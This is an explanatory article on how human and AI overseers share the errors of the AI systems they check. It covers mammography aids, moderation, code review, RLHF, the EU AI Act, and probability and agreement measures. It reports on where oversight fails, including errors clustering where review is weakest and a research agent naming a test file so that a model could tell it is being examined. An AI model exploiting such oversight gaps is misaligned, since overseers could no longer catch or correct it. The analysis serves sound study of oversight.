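# When overseers and the AI systems they supervise make the same mistakes

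## What it means for an overseer and a model to fail together

In human oversight of AI, people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, social media platforms, software companies and language model developers all rely on some version of it, and a second AI model increasingly does part of the watching. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists error detection among the aims of oversight, in which a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. How much error detection achieves depends on how often the checker fails on the cases where the system has failed, which their individual accuracy rates don't show.

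Suppose a model and a person check the same 1,000 cases, each containing a fault, and each misses 100 of them. If their errors are independent, knowing that the model failed on a case gives no hint of whether the person will. The person then misses 10% of the model's 100 misses, so 10 faults (1% of the total) get past both. If they instead fail on exactly the same cases, the person catches none of the faults the model missed, and all 100 get past both. The model and the person are each 90% accurate in both scenarios.

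Most real pairs fall between failing independently and always failing together. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), a proposal for auditing medical AI, gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that examines 1,000 diagnoses and finds that the clinician alone was wrong on 8%, the model alone on 6%, and both on 1.5%. The clinician's overall error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71% of cases, so double failures are about twice as common as independence would predict. The clinician's review is still valuable, because the clinician is right on four-fifths of the cases that the model gets wrong.

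### Overseers, misses and the right answer

An overseer is the person or model that checks an AI system's output and can correct or reject it. A joint miss is a case in which the system is wrong and the overseer fails to notice. The conditional miss rate is the share of the system's errors that the overseer fails to catch. In the example above, it is 10% if the errors are independent and 100% if they coincide. In the imaginary hospital, it would be 20%, assuming that a clinician who would have gone wrong alone also overlooks the model's error. That assumption matters because researchers can count how often two parties are both wrong when they judge the same cases separately, but an overseer usually sees the system's answer while checking it, and may do better or worse as a result.

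Errors can be false negatives, which miss something that is there, such as a tumour or a bug, or false positives, which report something that is not there. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues point out in *Computer Aided Detection* that false negatives are the more serious failure in breast screening. False positives can still put healthy women through needless tests and considerable distress. Overseers may also be far better placed to catch one kind of error than the other. For example, a reviewer who sees only what the machine has flagged can correct its false positives but has no chance to catch its false negatives.

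Counting joint misses requires a third source of truth, since neither the overseer nor the model noticed the problem. Researchers call this the reference standard, meaning the answer that a study counts as correct. It may be a biopsy result for a mammogram, but for an abusive post it is more likely to be a panel's verdict. If the panel has the same blind spot as the moderators, the study will record a joint miss as a correct decision.

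### Three routes to the same mistake

A faint tumour in dense breast tissue is hard for both a radiologist and a program to detect, because the image contains little evidence of it. This shared difficulty makes their errors overlap even though the two have had no contact. Alberdi and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed a British study of computer-aided detection, in which a program marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the reader to examine. Fifty readers had judged 180 cases with and without the marks. The program tended to mark the cancers that readers caught anyway, and it failed to mark most of those that they would have missed unaided.

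An overseer and a model can also fail together because of common teaching, even on cases that are not intrinsically hard. Suppose the moderators of a platform habitually misread a piece of regional slang as an insult. The platform trains a classifier on their decisions, the classifier learns to remove posts that contain the slang, and the same moderators review a sample of its removals and find nothing wrong. Anyone who knew the slang would have judged these posts correctly. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on systematically flawed human judgement will make errors that later human review is unlikely to catch. They also argue that training towards human approval removes the errors reviewers notice, so those that remain will cluster where review is weakest. That could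 happen even if the model never copied a mistake from its teachers. The teaching can also be indirect. Amoei and colleagues raise the possibility that a language model picks up from medical texts the same rules of thumb that mislead clinicians.

Finally, an overseer can fail with the machine by seeing its answer and deferring to it. Often the machine has flagged nothing, and the overseer relies on that. A reader notices something vague on a mammogram, sees that the program has not marked it, feels reassured and lets the patient go. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's answer, or the lack of one, over contrary evidence. According to Alberdi and colleagues, the term dates from a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight. That study distinguished errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission,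 in which they follow wrong advice.

This can happen even when readers are not lazy. In one study, the mammography program placed about two marks per case, a large share of them false, so an image with no marks could seem more informative than one with several. Alberdi and colleagues also suggest that readers who know the marks are coming may need stronger signs to become suspicious during their first look, before they have seen any marks. The program's presence would then affect their decisions even though they break no rule and never change their minds because of it.

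A pair of experiments by the same team separates shared difficulty from influence. Two comparable groups of readers examined the same mammograms, which included many cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly. The group working without the program's marks missed 27% of all the cancers, but 46% of those on images the program had left unmarked. Those cancers must have been harder to detect, since these readers had not seen the program's output. The group that saw the output missed 67% of the cancers on the unmarked images. The additional 21 percentage points reflect the program's influence, give or take any differences between the two groups.

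The split matters because a remedy for one route may do nothing for another. On these figures, hiding the program's output until the reader has decided would recover up to 21 points but leave the 46% unchanged. Catching those cancers takes different information, perhaps an ultrasound scan, or a reader with different strengths. When the overseer and the system have been taught the same error, it doesn't help to hide the system's answer or to add another reviewer from the same pool with the same training. The correction has to come from people who learned differently or from how events turned out.

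Influence is the easiest of the three to reduce, because the order of work is simple to change. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's. The order also affects the model. In a randomised trial they cite, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, against 3% when it answered first. The sample was only 58 cases, but the gap is large and suggests that an AI overseer also needs to work without seeing the answer it is checking.

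### Four settings in which people check machines

In breast screening programmes, a specialist reader examines each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to recall her for further tests. In double reading, two readers judge the same mammogram separately. Computer programs have marked suspicious areas for readers since 1998, and newer AI systems can replace one of the two readers.

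Content moderation means finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. Staff can't read anywhere near all the posts, so automatic classifiers remove some, send others to human moderators and leave the rest up. A harmful post that the classifier scores as harmless may reach a moderator only if a user reports it or an auditor samples it.

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it is accepted, usually in addition to automated tests. AI models now write many of these changes and also review them, so the overseer may be a person reading a model's code or one model reading another's.

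Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards outputs that people prefer. AI companies employ thousands of workers to compare several answers to the same prompt and choose the best, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict these choices and use it in place of the workers. If the workers overlook a mistake, training can reward the model for making it again.

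### What the law expects of the overseer

Regulators also rely on human review. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency people can have to trust a system's answers automatically or too much.

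These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of such products, so the later date applies to most radiology tools.

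Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the duty is only to enable awareness of it. That duty falls on the company that supplies the system, but some causes of the bias lie in how the organisation using it sets up the work. Awareness may also be a weak defence. In 1998 the mammography program's labelling warned users not to dismiss a finding because the program had failed to mark it, yet readers in the experiments above missed more of the unmarked cancers when they could see the program's output.

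Awareness of automation bias can only help overseers resist the system's influence. It does not help a reader see a faint tumour. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations, but it does not require anyone to check whether the overseers share them. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately. This safeguard relies on the two people making independent errors, which they may not do if both are looking at the same blurred image.

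### Are machine mistakes strange enough to catch?

There is a reasonable case that the worry about shared mistakes is overdone. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, in clusters, and often while admitting that they are unsure. Language models, they write, make mistakes at seemingly random points with no drop in confidence, and may be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong. The Yale Review's essay describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis picked were rather small, and the models' scores dropped substantially. Few adults checking the sum would subtract the small kiwis. If machines fail at things people find easy, people should be excellent checkers, and the pair should achieve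 complementarity, which means doing better together than either does alone.

Two studies suggest that a person gives a better second opinion on a model's answers than another model does, because a person's errors overlap less with the model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models answered 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the overlap was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two different models. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic images offered as legal evidence, the corresponding figures were 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models and 0.66 to 0.84 among four models. More refined measures, such as error consistency, also allow for the agreement that two accuracies would produce by chance.

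Better overseers can still share a model's mistakes, though. In the study by Shi and colleagues, committees of three people working without AI help were right on 62.5% of all the questions but on only 36.7% of those that one of the models, Anthropic's Sonnet, got wrong. Models' mistakes may also be getting less strange. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of how unevenly a model's skills compare with people's. In a worked example using just two tests, the index fell from 1.50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That is weak evidence of a trend, but the cabbage and kiwi examples do come from models that newer ones have overtaken.

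Unfamiliar mistakes can also be hard to spot. Schneier and Sanders conclude that safeguards built up over centuries to catch human error fit machine error badly, and that new ones are needed. Bowkis and colleagues describe an AI research agent that gives a test file a name revealing what the test is for, which could let the model under test work out that it is being examined. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, which is one reason a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

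The result that most challenges the optimistic view comes from an experiment in which the overseers and the model had different weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes how 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each assessed ten intensive-care cases, with and without an AI early-warning tool. The tool struggled with cases that the nurses handled easily alone, so they were well placed to catch its errors. When its predictions were most accurate, the nurses distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies 53% to 67% better than they did unaided. They did 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading, and made mistakes about patients they would otherwise have judged correctly. They might have kept their advantage if they had committed to an answer before seeing the prediction, or if the tool's errors had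 been obvious. Whether these changes would help could easily differ between a hospital ward and a code review.

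## Probability models of joint failure

Engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before people were asked to check AI. By the early 1980s, some hoped to make flight-control software extremely reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each output. If two versions each failed on one input in 1,000, and their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one input in a million. Mathematical work showed that separately written versions can fail together more often than this. A group at City University in London later applied the same mathematics to a radiologist working with a program that marks mammograms.

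### Separate work, shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who could each have written the program. They assigned each input the share of those programmers whose versions would fail on it, which later authors call the input's difficulty. Two programmers picked at random have no connection to each other, so their versions fail independently on any given input. If 30% of the population would get an input wrong, both versions fail on it 9% of the time.

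Across all inputs, however, the versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another, and someone picks the conditions at random before tossing both. Each coin then lands tails half the time, so independence would give two tails on 25% of tosses. The true figure is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 26%. If one coin lands tails, the 60% conditions are more likely to have been picked, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. Similarly, one version's failure suggests that the input is difficult, which makes the other versions more likely to fail on it.

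The gap is tiny for the coins because 40% and 60% are close together. It grows when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. In one hypothetical example from Eckhardt and Lee, the versions fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only one version in ten to fail. A majority vote among five versions then cuts failures about a hundredfold, but would cut them more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five under independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon found in an experiment that separately written programs do fail together more often than independence predicts.

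Majority voting can make errors more likely. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong about 65% of the time, and the error rate approaches 100% as the panel grows. A panel of overseers that decides by majority will therefore do worse than a single overseer on any case that deceives most of them. Letting any one overseer stop the output avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

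### Deriving the covariance

Now let the two parties be a machine and a person who look for faults in the same cases without seeing each other's work. Write m(x) for the probability that the machine misses the fault in case x, and h(x) for the probability that the person does. On any single case their misses are independent, so both miss it with probability m(x) × h(x). The overall rate of joint misses is the average of this product over all cases. Covariance is, by definition, the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which gives:

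P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance of m(x) and h(x)

The covariance is positive when the cases that are unusually hard for the machine tend to be unusually hard for the person too.

Suppose that 90% of cases are easy, and the machine and the person each miss 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each party misses 60% of those. Each then misses 7.8% of cases overall. Independence predicts joint misses on 0.078 × 0.078, or 0.6%, of cases. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6², or 3.6%, which is six times as high. The missing 3.0 percentage points are the covariance. In 10,000 cases, the count looks like this:

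| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Machine misses | 180 | 600 | 780 |
| Machine and person both miss | about 4 | 360 | about 364 |

Hard cases make up a tenth of the total but more than three-quarters of the machine's misses, so the cases the machine misses are much harder for the person than the usual mix. The person also misses 364 of these 780 cases, a conditional miss rate of 47%. A hospital that tested this person on the usual mix of cases would expect them to catch 92% of the machine's misses, but they would catch only 53%.

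Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily help. If better training eliminated every miss on the easy cases, for both the machine and the person, each one's overall miss rate would drop from 7.8% to 6%. Joint misses would stay at 3.6%, because nearly all of them were on hard cases, so the conditional miss rate would rise to 60%.

### Overseers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee drew both versions from the same population of programmers, so m(x) and h(x) are the same function and the covariance is the variance of difficulty, which can't be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two versions to come from different development methods, each with its own hard inputs. They showed that this lowers the chance of joint failure and in theory can bring it below what independence would give.

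The covariance becomes negative if the example above is changed so that the machine and the person find different cases hard, while each still misses 7.8% overall. On one tenth of cases the machine misses 60% and the person 2%, on another tenth the figures are reversed, and on the remaining 80% each misses 2%. Joint misses then fall to 0.27%, the person catches more than 96% of what the machine misses, and the covariance is about −0.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit comes from removing the positive covariance, since moving from shared hard cases to independent errors lowers the joint miss rate by 3.0 points, and going beyond independence lowers it by only another 0.3.

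Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. Littlewood and Miller had calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for one set and negative for the other, but the negative result came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors.

A different overseer can be worth having even if they are less accurate. Suppose a second person has a 20% chance of missing any case, easy or hard, which makes them much worse on average than the person who misses 7.8%. Because their chance of a miss never varies, the covariance is zero, and joint misses with the original machine come to 7.8% × 20%, or 1.6%, instead of 3.6%. This weaker overseer remains the better check on this machine until their miss rate passes 47%. Littlewood and colleagues make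 the same point about software, where two individually inferior methods can beat a pair of the best ones if they differ enough. They also warn that a second method can be so unreliable that its different weaknesses don't make up for it.

These formulas describe averages over the many programs, or people, that someone might have picked. A specific pair can do much better or worse than the average, so a hospital has to measure the covariance for its own radiologists and software.

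### A radiologist with a computer aid

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this reasoning to the program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and sets out two models of how a reader might work with it.

In the parallel model, the reader first examines the mammogram alone, then looks at the program's marks and gives each marked spot the same attention as the spots they found themselves. A cancer goes undiagnosed if neither the reader nor the program detects it, or if at least one does but the reader wrongly judges it harmless. The covariance formula gives the probability of the first case. The model matches how the designers meant people to use the program. However, Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers separate noticing from judging, or that the marks leave their judgement unaffected.

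Data from the British trial of 50 readers supported those doubts. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) calculated how much the program's marks could have helped. Without the marks, readers made 2,994 decisions about cancers and got 741 wrong, a miss rate of 24.7%. In 314 of the 741, the program had correctly marked the cancer. If readers had acted on every correct mark and otherwise decided as before, their miss rate would have been 14.3%. But the marks made no statistically significant difference. Readers passed over some cancers that the program had marked correctly, and they missed others that they had caught without it.

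The sequential model drops the assumption that any part of the reader's work is free of the program's influence. For each class of cancers, it needs only the program's failure rate and the reader's miss rate in the presence of a program success or a program failure:

P(reader misses) = P(program succeeds) × P(reader misses if program succeeds) + P(program fails) × P(reader misses if program fails)

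Strigini and colleagues define an index, t(x), as the reader's miss rate when the program fails minus their miss rate when it succeeds. If t(x) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the program is right. If it is 0, the reader's success doesn't depend on the program's at all. They illustrate the model with made-up figures of a realistic size:

| Cancers | Share in practice | Program misses | Reader misses if program succeeds | Reader misses if program fails | t(x) |
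|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 0.04 |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% | 0.50 |

On these figures, the reader and program together have a failure probability of 0.189. Making the program ten times less likely to miss easy cancers would lower this only to 0.187, even though easy cancers are 90% of the total, because readers detect them almost as often when the program misses them as when it marks them. The same tenfold improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 0.171. Even a perfect program would leave it at 0.166, because readers still miss some cancers that the program has marked, and any further reduction would require a change in the readers.

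Alberdi and colleagues concluded from this that developers could tune the program to be more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if its average accuracy stayed the same. They had not tried this, and the gain would depend on how far a given algorithm can be tuned that way.

The conditional miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. Strigini and colleagues imagine a trial in which difficult cancers make up 20% of the total, instead of the 10% seen in practice. The conditional miss rate would be 61% in the trial and 46% in practice, even though the reader and the program behave identically in both. A trial that includes extra difficult cases to save time can therefore make a reader and program look more prone to joint misses than they are in ordinary work.

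t(x) reflects both the machine's influence on the person and the difficulty they share. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, the machine and the person never saw each other's work. Someone who lumped all 10,000 cases into one class would still find that the person missed 47% of cases when the machine failed and about 5% when it succeeded, giving a t(x) of 0.42. Within the easy cases alone, or the hard cases alone, t(x) would be zero. Strigini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest thinking of t(x) as a "coherence index". Separating influence from shared difficulty requires comparing readers who see the machine's output with readers who don't, as in the same team's pair of experiments.

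### When the person and the AI share information

An overseer who sees the AI's answer has to decide how much it adds to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. Either flag on its own raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the same patient on separate evidence, the probability rises to 83.1%.

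Now suppose the AI has only reread the doctor's evidence, so it flags a patient whenever the doctor does. The AI's flag then adds no information, and the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who believes it is 83% is showing correlation neglect, treating two opinions as separate evidence when both rest partly on the same information. Amin and colleagues cite signs of this in financial decisions and among radiologists using AI. Decision theorists had long studied how to combine the opinions of experts who share information. *Combining Overlapping Information*, for instance, considers a decision-maker who believes the experts' opinions are dependent. Amin and colleagues ask what happens when the decision-maker doesn't realise that the opinions are dependent.

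In one model, a person estimates some quantity, such as how far a disease has progressed. There is a large pool of clues, each equal to the true value plus random noise. The person and the AI each average the clues they have. The information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each party's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so it rises with the number of clues.

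The marginal value of the AI's signal is how much it would reduce the person's expected error if they used it perfectly. What they actually gain is this marginal value minus a penalty for using the signal badly. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap could never lose by seeing the AI's answer, because they could always give it no weight. Someone who neglects the correlation counts the shared clues twice, and the penalty can outweigh the value of the new ones. Their expected squared error is:

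1/T + 2λa/T²

Here a is the AI's precision, and T is the sum of the AI's precision, the person's and that of whatever was known beforehand. The first part is the error the AI and the person would have if all the clues were separate. The second is the error added by the overlap, which disappears when λ is zero.

Amin and colleagues find three patterns as the AI improves, depending on the overlap. The table shows the results of their formulas for the three overlaps they plot, with the person's precision and the prior precision both set to 1.

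| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Never | AI precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (0.67) | AI precision below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | AI precision below 1.00 | Never | Above 1.00 |

When the overlap is below one half, most of the AI's clues are new to the person, and even a weak AI helps. With intermediate overlap, seeing a weak AI's answer makes the person less accurate on average. At an AI precision of 0.3, for example, the person's expected error rises from 0.500 to 0.511. At 0.9 it falls to 0.488, which is lower than the error of the person alone or the AI alone (0.526), so the pair achieves complementarity. At 1.3 the AI alone has an error of 0.435 and the assisted person 0.463, so involving the person gives a worse result than using the AI alone. When the overlap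 is high (above 0.75 at these settings), the assisted person is not the best choice at any level of AI precision.

This explains how a more accurate AI can be a less useful adviser. If its extra accuracy comes from getting better at what the person already knew, the value it adds to the person's judgment barely increases. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss. Alberdi and colleagues suggested something similar for mammography two decades earlier.

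### The overseer who never learns

In all three patterns, a sufficiently precise AI does better alone. Amin and colleagues call automation unavoidable if AI keeps improving while people's use of it stays the same. Their conclusion depends mostly on that condition. The person in their model neglects the overlap to the same degree no matter how many cases they have seen, and Amin and colleagues leave learning to future work.

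Learning could make the assisted person more accurate than the AI alone. At the intermediate overlap of 0.67 and an AI precision of 1.3, the AI alone had an error of 0.435, compared with 0.463 for the assisted person. If the person had learned to discount the shared clues correctly, their error would be 0.427, slightly lower than the AI's. Accuracy would then no longer be a reason to remove the person, though the small gain would still have to justify the person's time.

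Some evidence suggests that overseers learn about the machines they work with. Alberdi and colleagues describe how mammogram readers gradually built up a "biography" of the marking program. Readers often remarked that they had expected a particular mark, and sometimes dismissed it because they had already judged the feature harmless. Learning what the program misses is much harder. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, and one study put the program's sensitivity as high as 90%. At those rates, 5,000 mammograms would include fewer than five cancers that the program had missed. A reader who also missed them might not find out for years. Learning seems more plausible for programmers, because faulty AI-written code they approve may break something the same day.

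Experience can also make an overseer worse. Strigini and colleagues expected that, over time, readers might become better at spotting the program's failures or more complacent about its marks. Amin and colleagues assume that the person gathers the same clues with or without the AI. This assumption leaves out a familiar form of automation bias, in which people look less carefully because a machine is also checking, so it may make assistance seem safer than it is.

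Amin and colleagues also treat the overlap as fixed while the AI improves. This follows if each new model picks up more clues at random from the same pool, but they note that new sensors or working habits would change the overlap. Improvement itself might also change it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's approach to programs that engineers are still debugging, and examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. An AI model that learns from its overseers' corrections could likewise become more reliable but less different from its overseers, for the reason that Bowkis and colleagues give.

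An AI's precision may also stop rising. In the low-overlap example, the AI does better alone only once its precision passes 1.55. If all the clues it could ever access were worth only 1.2, the assisted person would always do better than the AI alone. A doctor who can examine the patient may be in this position. The exact thresholds are not very reliable, since most overseers accept or reject an answer instead of averaging it with their own estimate. The more reliable result is that showing someone an informative answer can make their decisions worse even if they are paying full attention.

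### How many overseers is a panel worth?

A hospital or an AI developer worried about joint misses might simply add more reviewers. A formula from survey statistics estimates how much that helps:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When n reviewers make correlated errors, their average judgement is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two reviewers, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from the variance of the error in the average judgement. Averaging n judgements divides that variance by n if the errors are independent, but only by n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) if they are correlated.

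Eight reviewers with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 are equivalent to 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent reviewers. Twenty are equivalent to about 3.0, and no panel can exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies the general problem and also finds that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

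In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by the same formula made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli then checked whether the models were just failing on items that people also find hard, measuring difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed. Shared difficulty of that kind would have produced a correlation of only about 0.06. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, difficulty is always relative to a particular population, and these models seem to share hard cases that don't divide people in the same way. If so, adding a person to such a panel may help more than adding a tenth model.

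An average correlation can hide clusters of more closely correlated judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Judges built on the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family contributed more than adding one with a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel didn't meaningfully beat its best member. This suggests that the effective number of votes alone isn't enough to decide whether a panel is worth its cost.

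The correlation also has to be between errors, since two competent reviewers will agree on most cases because both are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula to repeated judgements by the same model, and calculates the correlation separately for responses that were actually correct and those that were not. Pooling the two groups of responses made two models' judgements look much more correlated than the other models' judgements, but the difference disappeared when the groups were separated.

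Even with the right correlation, how many judges a panel is worth depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 AI judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes when they counted only right and wrong answers. When they measured how much the judges' departures from human opinion varied, the same panels were worth 4.2 to 6.5 human judges. They also proved that a more varied panel can be further from human opinion on average.

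For oversight, the main limitation of the effective number is that it doesn't determine how often all the reviewers miss the same fault. For example, two panels of eight reviewers could each have a 10% miss rate per reviewer and a correlation of 0.3, which makes both panels worth 2.6 independent reviewers. In the first panel, 3.2% of faults are invisible to everyone, and each reviewer misses a random 7% of the rest, so all eight miss 3.2% of faults. In the second, no fault is invisible, but each reviewer has only an even chance of seeing the subtlest 14.4% and misses about 3% of the rest, so all eight miss only 0.06%. If a single alarm is enough to stop a bad output, the second panel lets through less than a fiftieth as many as the first, but the two can't be told apart by their pairwise correlations.

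## How shared errors are measured

To measure how much the errors of a person and a model overlap, researchers give both the same cases, compare their answers with a reference standard, and sort the cases into four groups. Suppose the two judge 1,000 cases without seeing each other's answers. Each is wrong on 100 cases, and on 50 of those both are wrong:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
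| Person right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Person wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

### Raw agreement and error consistency

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which the overseer and the system are both right or both wrong. If both are right on 850 of 1,000 cases and both wrong on 50, raw agreement is 90%. Most of that agreement reflects their accuracy and isn't evidence that they think alike. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they will still agree on 82%. If each were right 95% of the time, they would agree on just over 90% of cases even with independent errors.

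The number of joint errors is more informative. If errors were independent, we would expect 10, but the table has 50, five times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that hospitals use this ratio to set their limits, for example by rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the expected number. The ratio is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because its maximum depends on the error rates. It can't exceed 10 when both parties are wrong on 10% of cases, but it could reach 100 when both are wrong on 1%.

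Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a way to compare human vision with image-recognition programs. They took Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between human raters, and applied it to whether each answer was right instead of to the answers themselves:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

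If their errors were independent, the two would be expected to agree on 82% of cases. The table's error consistency is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A score of 0 means the two agree only as often as independent errors would predict, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. A negative score means they tend to fail on different cases.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when both parties are equally accurate, the score equals the probability that one party copies the other's result, assuming it otherwise answers independently. In the table, copying on 44% of cases would produce about 44 joint errors, and chance would add about 6 on the remaining cases. Shared difficulty can produce the same score without any copying.

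Unequal accuracies make the score harder to interpret. The score can't reach 1 if the two parties have different error rates, and it is 0 if one party is never wrong, no matter how the other performs. Klein and colleagues recommend comparing models with people on test sets where people get about half the answers right. The score then equals the copying probability even if the models differ in accuracy.

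### What an overseer is worth

For oversight, the conditional miss rate matters more than either measure of agreement. The person is wrong on 50 of the model's 100 errors, so the conditional miss rate is 50%, assuming that someone who would get a case wrong alone would also miss the model's mistake on it. When the model is right, the person is wrong on 50 of 900 cases, or 5.6%. The person is therefore nine times as likely to be wrong when the model is wrong as when it is right.

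Error consistency can rank overseers in the wrong order. A second reviewer who was wrong on 300 cases, including all 100 of the model's errors, would have an error consistency with the model of 0.41. That is slightly lower than the first reviewer's 0.44, yet the second reviewer would catch none of the model's errors. A third reviewer who was also wrong on 300 cases, but independently of the model, would catch 70 of the model's 100 errors, compared with the first reviewer's 50.

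The conditional miss rate doesn't count the third reviewer's errors on cases the model gets right. The reviewer is wrong on 270 of those 900 cases, so if their answer always replaced the model's, they would correct 70 errors and introduce 270. They are useful only if their objections lead to a closer look at the case instead of an automatic correction. Anyone choosing an overseer therefore needs to know the overseer's error rate both when the model is wrong and when it is right.

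### When the wrong answers differ

If the correct answer to a question is A, and the person chooses B while the model chooses C, error consistency treats this as agreement because both are wrong. But an overseer who sees two different answers can tell that something needs checking, and would get no such warning if both had chosen B.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which they used to study how similarity affects AI models that judge or train other models. It has the same form as error consistency, but different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the calculation uses the probability that each model gives to every option:

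observed agreement = average over all questions of the sum, across options, of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

expected agreement = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to an option, and c₁ and c₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct one. Observed agreement is how often their answers would match if each model drew its answer at random according to its probabilities. Expected agreement is how often they would match if the models were independent, gave the correct option probabilities c₁ and c₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options.

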